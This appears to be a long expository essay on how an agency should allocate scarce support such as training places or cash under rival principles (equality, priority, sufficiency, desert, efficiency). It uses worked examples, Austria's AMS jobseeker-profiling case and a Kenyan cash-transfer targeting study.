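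Aleksandrov and colleagues suggest a shortcut that hands out items one at a time, each to a person whose receipt of it produces the lowest Gini at that point. This finds the best answer for A, B and C, giving the first unit to C and the second to A. But it can fail badly. Suppose F and G each have 2 and would gain 10 from a place, while H has 6 and would gain 1. With one place, giving it to H produces the lowest Gini (0.30, against 0.33 for F or G). With two, the shortcut gives the first to H and the second to F or G, for a Gini of 0.32. Giving the places to F and G would produce a Gini of 0.13.

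The example also shows that an agency can't always draw up one list and work down it as money arrives, since H gets support when there is one place but not when there are two. *Optimal allocations to heterogeneous agents with an application to stimulus checks*, a 2022 paper, derives a queue whose order doesn't depend on the total budget, but its planner compares each group's outcome with and without the next increment. Under a Gini objective, each person's case depends on everyone else's. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) makes this point about groups of people with the same characteristics. An agency maximising average income can decide about each group separately, but under a Gini-based objective the right decision for one group may change with the decisions for others. *Locally Robust Policy Learning* (2025) accordingly works with pairs of people, distinguishing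 cases where both get support, only one does, or neither does.

Measuring inequality by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, can make the search much easier. For a fixed target level m, supporting a candidate changes her squared distance from m by 2eᵢ(hᵢ + eᵢ/2 − m). The agency supports the X candidates with the lowest values of this expression, then repeats the exercise for other values of m. The ordering changes only where two candidates' values cross, so with 100 candidates there are at most 4,951 orderings to check. The sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the mean, so the best allocation found this way has the lowest possible variance.

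Körtner and Bach could handle 62,475 people because their objective is also a sum of separate terms for each person. It gives more weight to gains for people with worse predicted outcomes, but doesn't minimise inequality directly. A parameter controls how much more weight those gains get. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average gain of the worst-placed quarter from 1.91 to 2.48 months of work, while the average gain for everyone fell from 0.90 to 0.85. Körtner and Bach used the same predictions to choose the allocations and to measure their results, so errors in the predictions would not show up in these figures.

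The loss was small partly because the most useful programmes helped people with the worst prospects most. Körtner and Bach checked this by simulating effects while keeping the real distribution of prospects. The same increase in the parameter reduced the average gain by 2% when effects were larger for people with poor prospects, by 10.5% when effects were unrelated to prospects, and by 23% when they were larger for people with good prospects.

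### Support that can be divided

With cash, the agency can choose how much each person gets as well as who gets it. If the holding is itself money, each unit paid raises the recipient's holding by one, so the argument for equal effects applies to each small payment. The agency should keep paying whoever has least. When the poorest person catches up with the next poorest, the agency raises both together until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out.

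Suppose the agency has 5 units of money to divide among A, B and C, who hold 2, 4 and 1. The first unit brings C up to 2, level with A. The remaining 4 bring A and C up to 4, level with B, and the Gini falls from 0.29 to 0. Equal shares of 1.67 each would have left them with 3.67, 5.67 and 2.67, for a Gini of 0.17. Any money beyond 5 would be split equally among all three, so the two readings of strict equality lead to the same allocation once people are level.

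Here the order of payment doesn't depend on the budget, so nobody loses when the budget grows. With a budget of 3, C would get 2 and A would get 1, and a budget of 5 would add the other 2 to these payments. The agency needs accurate data on holdings but no estimate of effects. If it wants to equalize something that money buys, however, such as secure housing, people who get less security from each payment would need larger payments to reach the same level, and the agency would again have to predict effects.

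### Absolute or relative inequality

Suppose the agency has one indivisible unit to give to A, B or C. If A gets it, the three end up with 4, 4 and 1. If C gets it, they end up with 2, 4 and 5. The gaps between them add up to 6 either way, so an agency that counts only gaps has to draw lots between A and C. The Gini coefficient divides that sum by the number of people times their total holdings, which are 9 if A gets the unit and 11 if C does. It is therefore 0.22 if A gets the unit and 0.18 if C does, so an agency that minimises the Gini would give the unit to C.

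The Gini measures gaps relative to the average holding, so doubling everyone's holdings doubles every gap but leaves the Gini unchanged, and giving everyone the same extra amount lowers it without changing any gap. Multiplying the Gini by the average holding gives an absolute measure, equal to half the average gap between two people. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) uses this product as the loss of social welfare due to inequality. In the example, the product is 0.67 whichever of the two gets the unit.

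A relative measure takes the size of the total into account, even though it looks like a measure of equality alone. Strict egalitarianism doesn't settle whether it should. The absolute measure seems closer to strict egalitarianism, since it falls only when people's holdings move closer together on average.

The difference matters especially when the outcome is a probability. Suppose one jobseeker has a 10% chance of finding work and another has 20%, and a course would raise the first by 40 points or the second by 10. Their chances would be 50% and 20% if the first took the course, or 10% and 30% if the second did. The Gini of these chances is 0.21 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the first jobseeker should get the course. But the agency could just as well record the chance of staying unemployed, which would be 50% and 80% in the first case, or 90% and 70% in the second. The Gini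 is then 0.12 and 0.06, so the second jobseeker should get it. The absolute gap is 30 points in the first case and 20 in the second, whichever chance the agency records.

### Which index

Even relative measures that satisfy the transfer principle can rank the same allocations differently. Suppose three people hold 2, 4 and 12, and an agency has one unit of support to give. Giving it to the poorest person would add 1 to their holding, leaving 3, 4 and 12. Giving it to the middle person would add 6, leaving 2, 10 and 12. The Gini is 0.32 if the poorest person gets the unit and 0.28 if the middle person does, so an agency using the Gini would help the middle person. The Atkinson index, another common measure, has a parameter that sets how much weight low holdings get. With the parameter set to 2, the index is 0.29 if the poorest person gets the unit and 0.45 if the middle person does, so an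 agency using it would help the poorest.

Some measures aimed at the worst off don't satisfy the transfer principle. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) proposes maximising the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of people, and shows that this objective violates the principle. If α is a half, for example, a transfer between the two poorest of four people doesn't change the average of the poorer half, so the objective ranks the two distributions equally.

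Kitagawa and Tetenov use real data to show how much the choice can matter. Their objectives weight incomes by rank. In the standard Gini version, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the poorest person to 1 for the middle one and 0 for the richest. A stricter version gives the poorest a weight of 5 and the middle person about 0.3. The standard version equals average income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, so it increases with average income as well as with equality.

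They applied these objectives to 9,223 adults from an American experiment that had offered job training and job-search help to a random two-thirds of applicants. They looked for the best eligibility rules based on years of education and previous earnings. Among rules that set a simple cut-off on each, the one that maximised average earnings admitted 95% of applicants. The best rule under the standard Gini objective admitted 80%, and the best under the stricter version admitted 52%.

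The effect on inequality was small. The reported figures imply a Gini of 0.558 with no training, 0.550 with training for everyone, and 0.543 under the rule that admits 80%. Training added only about $1,200 to average earnings of $15,300 over 30 months, so no way of allocating it could have changed the distribution much. Places were not limited in this exercise, so the 80% rule excluded people the agency could have trained, which a full-use condition would not allow.

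### Equality among whom

Kitagawa and Tetenov counted inequality only among the people in the experiment, for simplicity, and noted that policymakers probably care more about the whole population. Whom the agency counts can change who should get the place. D and E, with holdings of 2 and 3, were closest together when E got the place. Suppose the population also includes eight ineligible people who each have 8. If D gets the place, she reaches 8 while E stays at 3, and the Gini for all ten people is 0.06. If E gets it, D has 2 and E has 4, and the Gini is 0.12. Counting everyone, the agency should help D, the poorer of the two.

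This makes the earlier result much less strange. D's large gain made her unequal to E but brought her level with most of society. Public support is meant for people who have less than others, so the wider population is usually the better comparison. Kitagawa and Tetenov show how to include it by combining the candidates' predicted outcomes with the known distribution for everyone else, weighting each group by its size. They assume that the programme doesn't change what everyone else has. That is reasonable for a small scheme but less so for a large one, where taxpayers bear the cost and trained jobseekers may compete with people already in work.

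### Equality over what period

A medical student may earn less than a warehouse worker this year but much more over a lifetime. An agency that equalises this year's incomes would support the student, while one that equalises lifetime incomes would support the worker. Neither the Gini nor any other index can determine which is right, because the agency must choose which holdings to measure before it can calculate the index.

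According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice, strict egalitarians usually don't favour equality at a single starting point, because large inequalities can develop later. Even the more common requirement of equal incomes in every period lets wealth diverge if some people save more than others, so its supporters usually add a rule about saving. Equalising starting points may also require more redistribution than it seems to, since children begin with what their parents have, and parents who have lost their money would need to be given more.

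Looking at each period separately can also hide what happens over time. Suppose one person has 2 this year and 10 next year, while another has 10 and then 2. They are unequal in both years but equal over the two. In a second pair, one person has 4 every year and the other has 6. Their gap is only 2 in any one year, but their totals differ by 20 after ten years. An agency that looks only at this year would prioritize the first pair's gap over the second's.

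Lifetime equality would require the agency to forecast decades of income, but the American training data covered 30 months. A more practical approach is to count what people have received so far, including support from earlier rounds, because this relies on records instead of forecasts. Someone who has already had a training place would then enter the next round with a higher holding. This approach would still favour the medical student, whose high earnings lie ahead.

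## Rival principles: priority, sufficiency, desert and efficiency

An agency that considers only the gap between D and E gives its one training place to E, who has more than D and would gain less from the course. Defenders of priority, of John Rawls's difference principle and of efficiency would give it to D, though for different reasons.

### Priority

In a 1991 lecture, the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out the priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He drew a comparison with people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived further down. In the same way, a poor person's claim to help comes from how little she has, and would be just as strong if nobody had more.

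Kuppler and colleagues turn priority into an allocation rule by giving support less moral value the more its recipient already has. Let w(h) be the moral value of a holding h, where w increases with h at a decreasing rate. Giving candidate i a place raises their holding from hᵢ to hᵢ + eᵢ, which adds w(hᵢ + eᵢ) − w(hᵢ) in moral value. The agency serves the X candidates for whom this gain is largest. It can assess each candidate separately, so 100 candidates need only 100 calculations.

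A, B and C have holdings of 2, 4 and 1 and effects of 2, 3 and 4. The choice between them depends on how quickly w flattens, which the priority view doesn't specify. If w is the logarithm of the holding, a place is worth 0.69 for A, 0.56 for B and 1.61 for C, so A and C get the two places, as they do under equal outcomes. If w is the square root, the figures are 0.59, 0.65 and 1.24, and B replaces A. The square root still favours poorer people, but too weakly to offset B's larger gain.

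*From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes a simpler rule, the need principle. The agency ranks candidates by how far they are from some important state, such as survival or being able to fulfil their social roles, and ignores how much the support would help. In the example, this means ranking the worst-off first, so A and C get the places.

Equality and priority often select the same people. If support has the same effect e on everyone, the gain w(h + e) − w(h) is largest for the people with the lowest holdings, because w is steepest there. Under both principles, the agency then ranks the worst-off first, so nobody could tell from the list of recipients which one it held.

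They diverge when effects differ. A defender of priority gives D the place whatever the curve, since D is poorer than E and would also gain more. She also ignores everyone else's holdings, so adding eight people who each have 8 doesn't change her answer, although it changed the answer for the agency minimising the Gini. Only the egalitarian has any reason to leave a place empty or make someone poorer to narrow a gap, and this is the basis of the levelling-down objection.

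### The difference principle

Rawls's difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Like strict egalitarians, he starts from equal respect for persons. But if paying some people more raises output and the poorest end up with more as a result, insisting on equal incomes would harm the people equality was supposed to protect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if income differences had no effect on how hard people work, the difference principle would become a form of strict equality.

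Rawls meant the principle for a society's main institutions, such as its tax system, so an agency can only adapt it. The natural way to do so is to choose the allocation that leaves the lowest holding as high as possible. A and C then get the places, because supporting them leaves nobody below 4, whereas supporting A and B leaves C at 1 and supporting B and C leaves A at 2. Between D and E, the place goes to D, because the lowest holding is then 3 instead of 2.

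This version gives the worst-off person absolute precedence. Suppose there is one place and C would gain only 0.1 from it. C still gets it because that raises the lowest holding from 1 to 1.1, even though it would have raised A's from 2 to 4. The priority view would give the place to A with the logarithm and to B with the square root. Absolute precedence is also sensitive to error, since one wrong prediction about who has least can change who gets the place.

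### Sufficiency

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. Suppose ten people each need 5 units of some resource to survive and there are only 40 units. With equal shares of 4, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt thought that people who care about equality are usually troubled by some people having too little, not by inequality itself. As Kuppler and colleagues put it, nobody worries about the gap between millionaires and billionaires.

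Defenders of sufficiency have to say how much is enough. Kuppler and colleagues cite a list of basic needs that begins with physical health and autonomy, and a more demanding standard from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that people have enough to take part in society as equals. Under their allocation rule, a person receives support if what she has would otherwise fall below the threshold.

With a threshold of 3, A and C qualify, and giving them the two places lifts everyone above it. With a threshold of 1.5, only C qualifies, and the principle doesn't determine who gets the other place. With a threshold of 5, all three qualify for two places, so the agency needs a further rule. To bring as many people as possible to 5, it should support B and C, who would end with 7 and 5. To minimise the total shortfall, it should support A and C, which leaves a shortfall of 2, compared with 3 if it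 supports B and C.

Counting how many people reach the line gives an agency an incentive to choose those just below it. Here it would choose B, who has 4, over A, who has 2. An agency judged by the number of people it lifts out of poverty has the same incentive.

### Desert

The case for desert rests on respect for people as responsible agents. If someone has worked hard, contributed or made sacrifices, treating her like someone who did none of this ignores what she did. Defenders commonly propose contribution, effort and the burdens a person bore as grounds for deserving more of what people produce together. Kuppler and colleagues suggest that an employment agency could favour jobseekers who have contributed most to public welfare, or members of groups that society has historically marginalised, who might deserve compensation.

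The example can't settle who would get a training place under a desert principle, because holdings and effects don't show who deserves one. The agency could rank candidates by how deserving they are, as in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, or try to minimise the distance between what people have and what they deserve, as Kuppler and colleagues describe. Under the second rule, any allocation could be just, depending on what people deserve. If A deserved 4, B 7 and C 1, the agency should support A and B, the most unequal of the three allocations.

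The main difficulty is deciding what counts as deserving. Citizens disagree about it, and productive contribution depends partly on talent, which is largely luck. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s, when it was scarce. Its members relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which gave great weight to economic status and reflected their own values. Basing desert on a prediction adds another problem, because a candidate could lose a place for not making a contribution she has not yet had the chance to make.

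### Efficiency

Under efficiency, the agency ranks candidates by how much they would gain from support and serves those at the top. B and C get the places, and total holdings rise by 7, compared with 6 if A and C were chosen. The argument for this is stronger than the word "efficiency" suggests, because each person's gain counts the same, and an agency that gives a place to someone who would gain little denies someone else a larger benefit.

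Efficiency doesn't always favour unequal results. A kidney may add the most years of life for the patient who would otherwise die soonest, so need and efficiency can support the same choice. Efficiency is also easy to confuse with choosing the people who will be best off afterwards. Das gives the example of selective public schools, which admit gifted pupils who will do well even if the school adds little. If A, B and C compete for one place, C would gain the most, rising from 1 to 5, but B would end up highest, at 7. Agencies may slip into choosing the people who will end up best off because it is much easier to predict how well recipients will do than how much of their success the support will cause.

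### What each rule needs to know

| Principle | What the agency must predict | Who gets the two places |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Holdings and effects | A and C |
| Priority | Holdings and effects | A and C, or B and C if w flattens slowly |
| Need ranking | Holdings | A and C |
| Difference principle | Holdings and effects, especially among the worst off | A and C |
| Sufficiency | Who falls below the threshold, and effects if places run short | A and C with a threshold of 3 |
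| Desert | Past or future conduct | Unknown |
| Efficiency | Effects | B and C |

A model that predicts who will stay unemployed lets an agency rank people by need. The agency can't use it to allocate support efficiently unless it also assumes something about who benefits from help. Webb (2025), in *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice*, accordingly treats the choice of what a clinical model predicts as a question of distributive justice.

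### Local justice and mixed principles

Institutions rarely follow a single principle. The political theorist Jon Elster studied how they allocate scarce goods and burdens, a subject he called local justice in 1992. It concerns decisions by fairly independent bodies, such as transplant services and draft boards, whose rules differ by sector, while the theories of Rawls and others concern society as a whole. The study of local justice is mainly descriptive, so it explains why an agency uses a rule, not whether the rule is right.

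Das applies Elster's work to algorithmic systems. Most American homelessness services prioritize the most vulnerable, whereas battlefield medics treat those they can help most, passing over people who will recover anyway and people who can't be saved. Transplant services often put the sickest patients first, even though operating on healthier ones earlier might save more years of life. Das attributes this practice to the harm done when people feel that society could abandon them.

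An agency can combine principles by weighting them. Suppose it scores need as the distance below 4, giving A 2, B 0 and C 3, and gain as the effect of support, giving A 2, B 3 and C 4. If need has weight v and gain has weight 1 − v, A's total is always 2 and B's is 3(1 − v). C always comes first. B takes the other place if v is below a third, and A takes it if v is higher. The choice of weight therefore decides between the efficient and the equal allocation, though it may look technical.

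Agencies can also rank principles, using a lower-ranked one only to break ties under a higher-ranked one. Some homeless shelters put people fleeing domestic violence first, for example. A finely graded score produces hardly any ties, so the second principle rarely has any effect. Grouping candidates into broad bands gives it more influence.

According to Elster, agencies arrive at these mixtures through bargaining as well as argument. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* argues that the parties who depend least on the others have the most power. This puts jobseekers in a weak position, since most have nowhere else to go. Das adds that decisions that each seem just locally can together leave one group badly off, for instance if the same people fall just below every cut-off.

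### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to give the most help to jobseekers with middling job prospects. In 2016 it began developing a statistical model, known as AMAS, to estimate jobseekers' chances of working a certain number of days within a set period. A judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists the model's inputs, including age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career and the regional labour market. The model did not use information about motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

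*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a 2020 study by Doris Allhutter and colleagues, gives the thresholds. People with at least a 66% chance of working 90 days in the next seven months counted as having high prospects, and those with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years counted as having low prospects. Everyone else went into the middle group, which was to receive the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Advisers would still make the final decision.

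This policy resembles battlefield triage, and it is efficient if help does most for people in the middle. But the agency needed to know how much support would raise people's chances of work, and the model estimated only the chances themselves. Körtner and Bach's Swiss estimates give some reason to doubt that the middle group gains most, since vocational training helped the worst-placed jobseekers most, although language courses did more for the next group up. Swiss data from 2003 can't show what would have happened in Austria, but they show that who benefits most can vary by programme.

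A strict egalitarian would object even if the assumption were true. Suppose three jobseekers have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of finding work, and a course would add 10 points for any of them. The gaps between each pair add up to 120 points. Giving the course to the middle person leaves that total unchanged, while giving it to the person with the lowest chance reduces it to 100.

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it, arguing that it lacked a sufficient legal basis and amounted to automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. In 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set aside that ruling and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, because advisers could override the score. Eurofound's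 *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal.

Eurofound also describes the judgment as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer exists. VOL.AT reports that the ban forced the AMS to delete all its data and development work in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the 2025 ruling that the agency would not revive the tool. The litigation concerned data protection and did not settle whether the middle group should have come first.

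### Poorest or most helped: the Kenyan study

Cash programmes usually favour the poorest. They reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), and many use a simple model to predict which households are poorest and pay those first. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) tested whether these households also gain the most.

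They used a randomised trial in rural western Kenya run with the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. Households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages received about $1,000, or three quarters of an average household's yearly spending. An earlier working paper of the same title, by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), describes the method. They used 16 characteristics, such as household size and assets, to predict how much each of 4,749 households would consume per head without the money and how much the money would raise its total consumption. They trained the models for each prediction on other households, so that no household's own outcome influenced its prediction. They then compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most.

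The most deprived half and the half that gained most shared only 26% of their members for consumption and 45% for income. They would share about 50% if poverty and gains were unrelated. The most deprived half consumed 45% less per head than the half that gained most. But the average household gain was about $405 in the half that gained most, 64% more than the $247 in the most deprived half.

Household size accounts for much of this contrast. The most deprived households had about three members and those that gained most had about six, although every household received the same sum. Dividing the average gains by average household size gives roughly $83 per person for the most deprived and $67 for the others. Giving money to large households produces a larger total gain, as efficiency requires, but not necessarily a larger gain per person. The choice between the groups also affects how many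 female-headed households receive money, since women headed 43% of the most deprived households and only 20% of those that gained most.

The conflict also depends on which outcome is measured. The working paper found some evidence that deprived households gained more on an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals.

Haushofer and colleagues then asked whom a planner should pay if she can afford to help only half the households. Their planner follows the priority rule, with w(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α, where y is consumption per head and α controls how quickly w flattens. At α = 0 she maximises the total gain. When α is above 0, an extra dollar counts half as much for someone who consumes ln 2/α dollars more.

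| α | Extra consumption that halves a dollar's value | Share of most deprived half served | Share of most helped half served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None does | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | $693 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $92 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $46 | 96% | 29% |

The working paper concluded that over this whole range the planner would serve at least as many of the most helped households as of the most deprived. In the published figures, the planner begins to serve more of the most deprived somewhere between α = 0.001 and α = 0.0075. Haushofer and colleagues now conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive here unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. Whether it is extreme to halve the value of a dollar over a $92 difference is a moral judgement. A follower of Rawls would go further, since the difference principle corresponds to α growing without limit.

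The researchers had also planned to test an objective that penalises inequality directly, but comparing every pair of households took too much computing power. The results therefore concern efficiency and priority, and don't show which households a strict egalitarian would pay. They also come from only one programme. The working paper suggests that an agency could give cash to those who gain most while other programmes remove whatever stops the poorest from benefiting as much.

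### What the public prefers

One way to settle such conflicts is to ask people. Das describes a system in which stakeholders build models of their own views, and the models then vote on an allocation. Das also describes a method for estimating how much weight the public would give to patients' characteristics when allocating kidneys. But people's preferences can include their prejudices, as the Seattle committee showed.

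In an experiment on homelessness services, *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), Amanda Kube, Das, Patrick Fowler and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik asked non-experts recruited online which households should get the limited places in more intensive housing assistance. Participants could favour the more vulnerable household or the one that would benefit more from the extra help. When the researchers expressed vulnerability or benefit in numbers, individual participants were very consistent in following one principle or the other.

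However, when people saw predictions of how households would fare under different services, they switched from favouring the vulnerable to favouring the better outcome about a third of the time. Adding predicted risks to the descriptions of households strengthened whichever preference people already had. An agency that lets the public choose the principle therefore has to decide first which predictions to show them, and that decision will influence their choice.

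## What comparing people's resources requires

The examples so far have assumed that an agency can compare holdings such as A's 2 and C's 1. Kuppler and colleagues hold that any measure of resources must be cardinal, so that the size of a difference between two figures has meaning, and interpersonally comparable, so that an agency can truly say one person has more than another.

Some allocation rules need less information about people's resources. A lottery needs none, and an agency that serves the worst-off first needs to know only how people rank. An agency that minimises the Gini coefficient needs more than Kuppler and colleagues' condition, because the coefficient makes sense only for quantities with a true zero, which many cardinal measures lack.

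### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensations. Its 19 members still disagreed when it finished in 1940, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens offered an answer in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He treated measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numerals without losing information.

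On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. If a housing officer grades three flats 1, 2 and 3 from worst to best, she could write 1, 5 and 100 instead and her readers would learn just as much. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of differences also have meaning, so the only changes that preserve the information are multiplying every figure by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the Fahrenheit figures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only change that preserves the information is multiplying, as in converting pounds to pence, and someone with £200 has twice as much as someone with £100 in any currency.

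The scale used to measure resources limits which statistics make sense. A median requires only that the figures can be ranked, while an average requires a scale with equal intervals. The coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the figures divided by their average, requires a ratio scale, as does the Gini coefficient, which also divides by the average.

Stevens insisted that a scale needs some procedure behind it. Equal steps on a thermometer correspond to equal expansions of a substance, but nothing similar shows that the step from 3 to 4 on a ten-point rating of housing quality equals the step from 7 to 8. Treating a variable as belonging to a particular type of scale is an empirical assumption (Narens, 1981). Stevens didn't want to ban psychologists from averaging ordinal scores, since this often gave useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that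 the steps are unequal.

An agency with only ordinal data can still learn something about inequality. Yalonetzky describes a growing literature on measures for such data. Some rise when people move away from the middle categories towards the two ends, and can be calculated without knowing how far apart the categories are.

### Comparing one person with another

A sound scale for each person doesn't by itself allow comparisons between people. Suppose two jobseekers rate how secure they feel each month from 0 to 10. If each uses the scale consistently, the agency can tell when either feels more secure than before. But if one answers 6 and the other 4, the agency doesn't know whether the first feels more secure or just gives higher ratings.

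In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen set out to classify comparisons between people by which changes to their figures preserve the information. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains the main types, and *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) lists the statements that each type makes meaningful. The examples below use the earlier figures for A, B and C, with holdings of 2, 4 and 1 and effects of 2, 3 and 4.

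| What the agency can compare between people | Changes to the figures that do no harm | A statement that then has meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | A would rather have a course than cash |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | A has less than B |
| Differences | A common change of unit, plus a separate constant for each person | B would gain more from a place than A |
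| Levels and differences (full comparability) | A common change of unit, plus one constant for everyone | The gap between A and B is twice the gap between A and C |
| Ratios | A common change of unit only | B has twice as much as A |

An agency that wants the smallest possible gap needs to compare both levels and differences. Suppose D has 2 and would gain 6 from a place, while E has 3 and would gain 1. If the agency knows only the order of the possible holdings, it can tell that whoever gets the place will end up ahead, but not by how much. If it knows only the gains, it can't tell who starts behind, or whether D's gain would close a gap or open one.

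With poorer information, the agency has to move towards other principles. Roberts reviews proofs that assume a few standard conditions, such as that an option better for everyone is better overall, and that the agency treats people symmetrically. Under these conditions, if the agency can compare only levels, and gives worse-off people at least as much weight as others, it has to judge each option by its worst-off person, as in Rawls's difference principle. If it can compare only differences, it has to add up everyone's gains, as under efficiency. The choice between Rawls and efficiency therefore depends on what an agency can compare as well as on its moral views.

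When all the places are identical, an agency that follows efficiency can rank candidates by their gains without knowing the exact size of each gain. A ranking is not enough when the agency must weigh one person's gain against the combined gains of several others. In Roberts's example, one person would gain more than either of two others would lose, but the two together might lose more than the first would gain. An agency faces the same problem when it chooses between giving one person a long course and giving two people short ones.

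Even with full comparability, an agency can't tell from people's figures whether the whole population is destitute or rich, because adding 1,000 to every figure would leave the rankings and the differences between people unchanged. To apply a sufficiency threshold, the agency also has to fix some level independently, such as the cost of an adequate diet.

Full comparability also restricts how an agency can trade equality against the total. Roberts shows that if the agency judges holdings of 10 and 10 to be exactly as good as 8 and 14, it must also judge 10 and 10 to be exactly as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18, because these comparisons differ only in the scale's unit and starting point. Many people would object more strongly to 6 and 18 because the inequality is larger, but the agency can't take that view without a scale that carries more information.

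### Why the Gini needs a true zero

Suppose one pair of people has holdings of 1 and 2, and a richer pair has 10 and 14. The Gini is 0.17 for the poorer pair and 0.08 for the richer pair. If the agency adds 10 to every holding, the poorer pair has 11 and 12 and the richer pair has 20 and 24. The Ginis are then 0.02 and 0.05, so the richer pair is now more unequal by this measure. The absolute gaps remain 1 and 4.

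An agency can face this choice in practice. If the figures are monthly incomes in hundreds of pounds, the extra 10 might be the value of free health care and schooling, which statisticians can include or leave out.

Where the agency sets zero can also change who gets support. When D and E competed for one place, the Gini was 0.23 if D got it and 0.17 if E did, so E came first. Suppose each pays 2 in rent, and the agency now counts only what is left after rent. D has 0 and would have 6 with the place, while E has 1 and would have 2. The Gini is then 0.36 if D gets the place and 0.50 if E does, so the place goes to D, although nobody's circumstances have changed. The absolute gaps are still 5 and 2, so an agency that compared only these gaps would choose E either way.

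Priority can have the same problem. With the logarithm as the measure of moral value, the two places went to A and C. If the agency adds 10 to all three holdings, a place is worth 0.15 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for C, and B replaces A. The exponential function in the Kenyan cash study avoids this, because adding a constant to everyone's consumption multiplies every gain in moral value by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. The planner's parameter α still depends on the unit, so she would have to restate it if she switched from dollars to shillings.

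Debts cause problems for the Gini index even when resources are measured in money, which has a true zero. If one candidate owes 5 and another has 10, the formula gives a Gini of 1.5, although the index should never exceed 1. If one owes 5 and the other has 5, total holdings are zero and the Gini is undefined.

### Chances of work and chances of unemployment

Probabilities also have a true zero, but they have an upper limit too, so an agency can measure either the chance of an outcome or the chance of its opposite. Suppose two jobseekers have chances of finding work of 0.1 and 0.2, and two others have chances of 0.8 and 0.9. The Gini is 0.17 for the first pair and 0.03 for the second. If the agency uses their chances of staying unemployed instead, the first pair has 0.9 and 0.8, the second has 0.2 and 0.1, and the Ginis become 0.03 and 0.17.

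Both descriptions are accurate. Of the two jobseekers with poor prospects, one is twice as likely as the other to find work, and of the two with good prospects, one is twice as likely as the other to stay unemployed. This is why the earlier choice of who should take a course reversed when the agency recorded unemployment instead of employment.

Health economists meet the same problem with any indicator that has an upper limit. They call figures measured up from the bottom attainments and figures measured down from the top shortfalls. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, proposed that inequality rankings should be consistent whichever figures are used, and found that relative rankings are not. Absolute gaps are consistent because, on a scale from 0 to 1, attainments of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by the same amount as the corresponding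 shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.2.

The requirement may be too strict. *Consistent comparisons of attainment and shortfall inequality* (2016) splits it into two conditions. The first is that the ranking by shortfalls should correspond to the ranking by attainments, which seems undeniable. The second is that the agency should use the same measure for both, which the paper rejects as too demanding. An agency could avoid contradicting itself by always applying the Gini to chances of finding work, after converting any data on chances of unemployment.

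The agency still has to justify its decision to count employment. *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* argues that relative inequality in attainments and relative inequality in shortfalls embody fundamentally different judgements about equity. If the agency measures relative inequality in chances of work, doubling everyone's chance leaves inequality unchanged, so chances of 0.1 and 0.2 count as equally unequal to chances of 0.2 and 0.4. If it measures relative inequality in chances of unemployment, halving everyone's risk leaves inequality unchanged. An agency with no reason to prefer either judgement is better off using absolute gaps.

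### Decisions that need less

Lotteries and equal cash payments require no comparison of people's holdings or gains. Ranking people from worst off to best off requires comparing only their levels of resources, if the agency accepts that ranking as its principle. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* treats need this way. The agency could replace everyone's holdings with any other figures in the same order and still serve the same people.

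An agency may instead use the ranking because it minimises inequality, which the earlier proof showed for support that raises everyone's holding equally. The agency then relies on a comparison of gains as well, and whether two gains are equal depends on the scale used to measure them. A payment of 1 adds the same amount to a holding of 2 as to a holding of 10, but it raises the first by 50% and the second by 10%.

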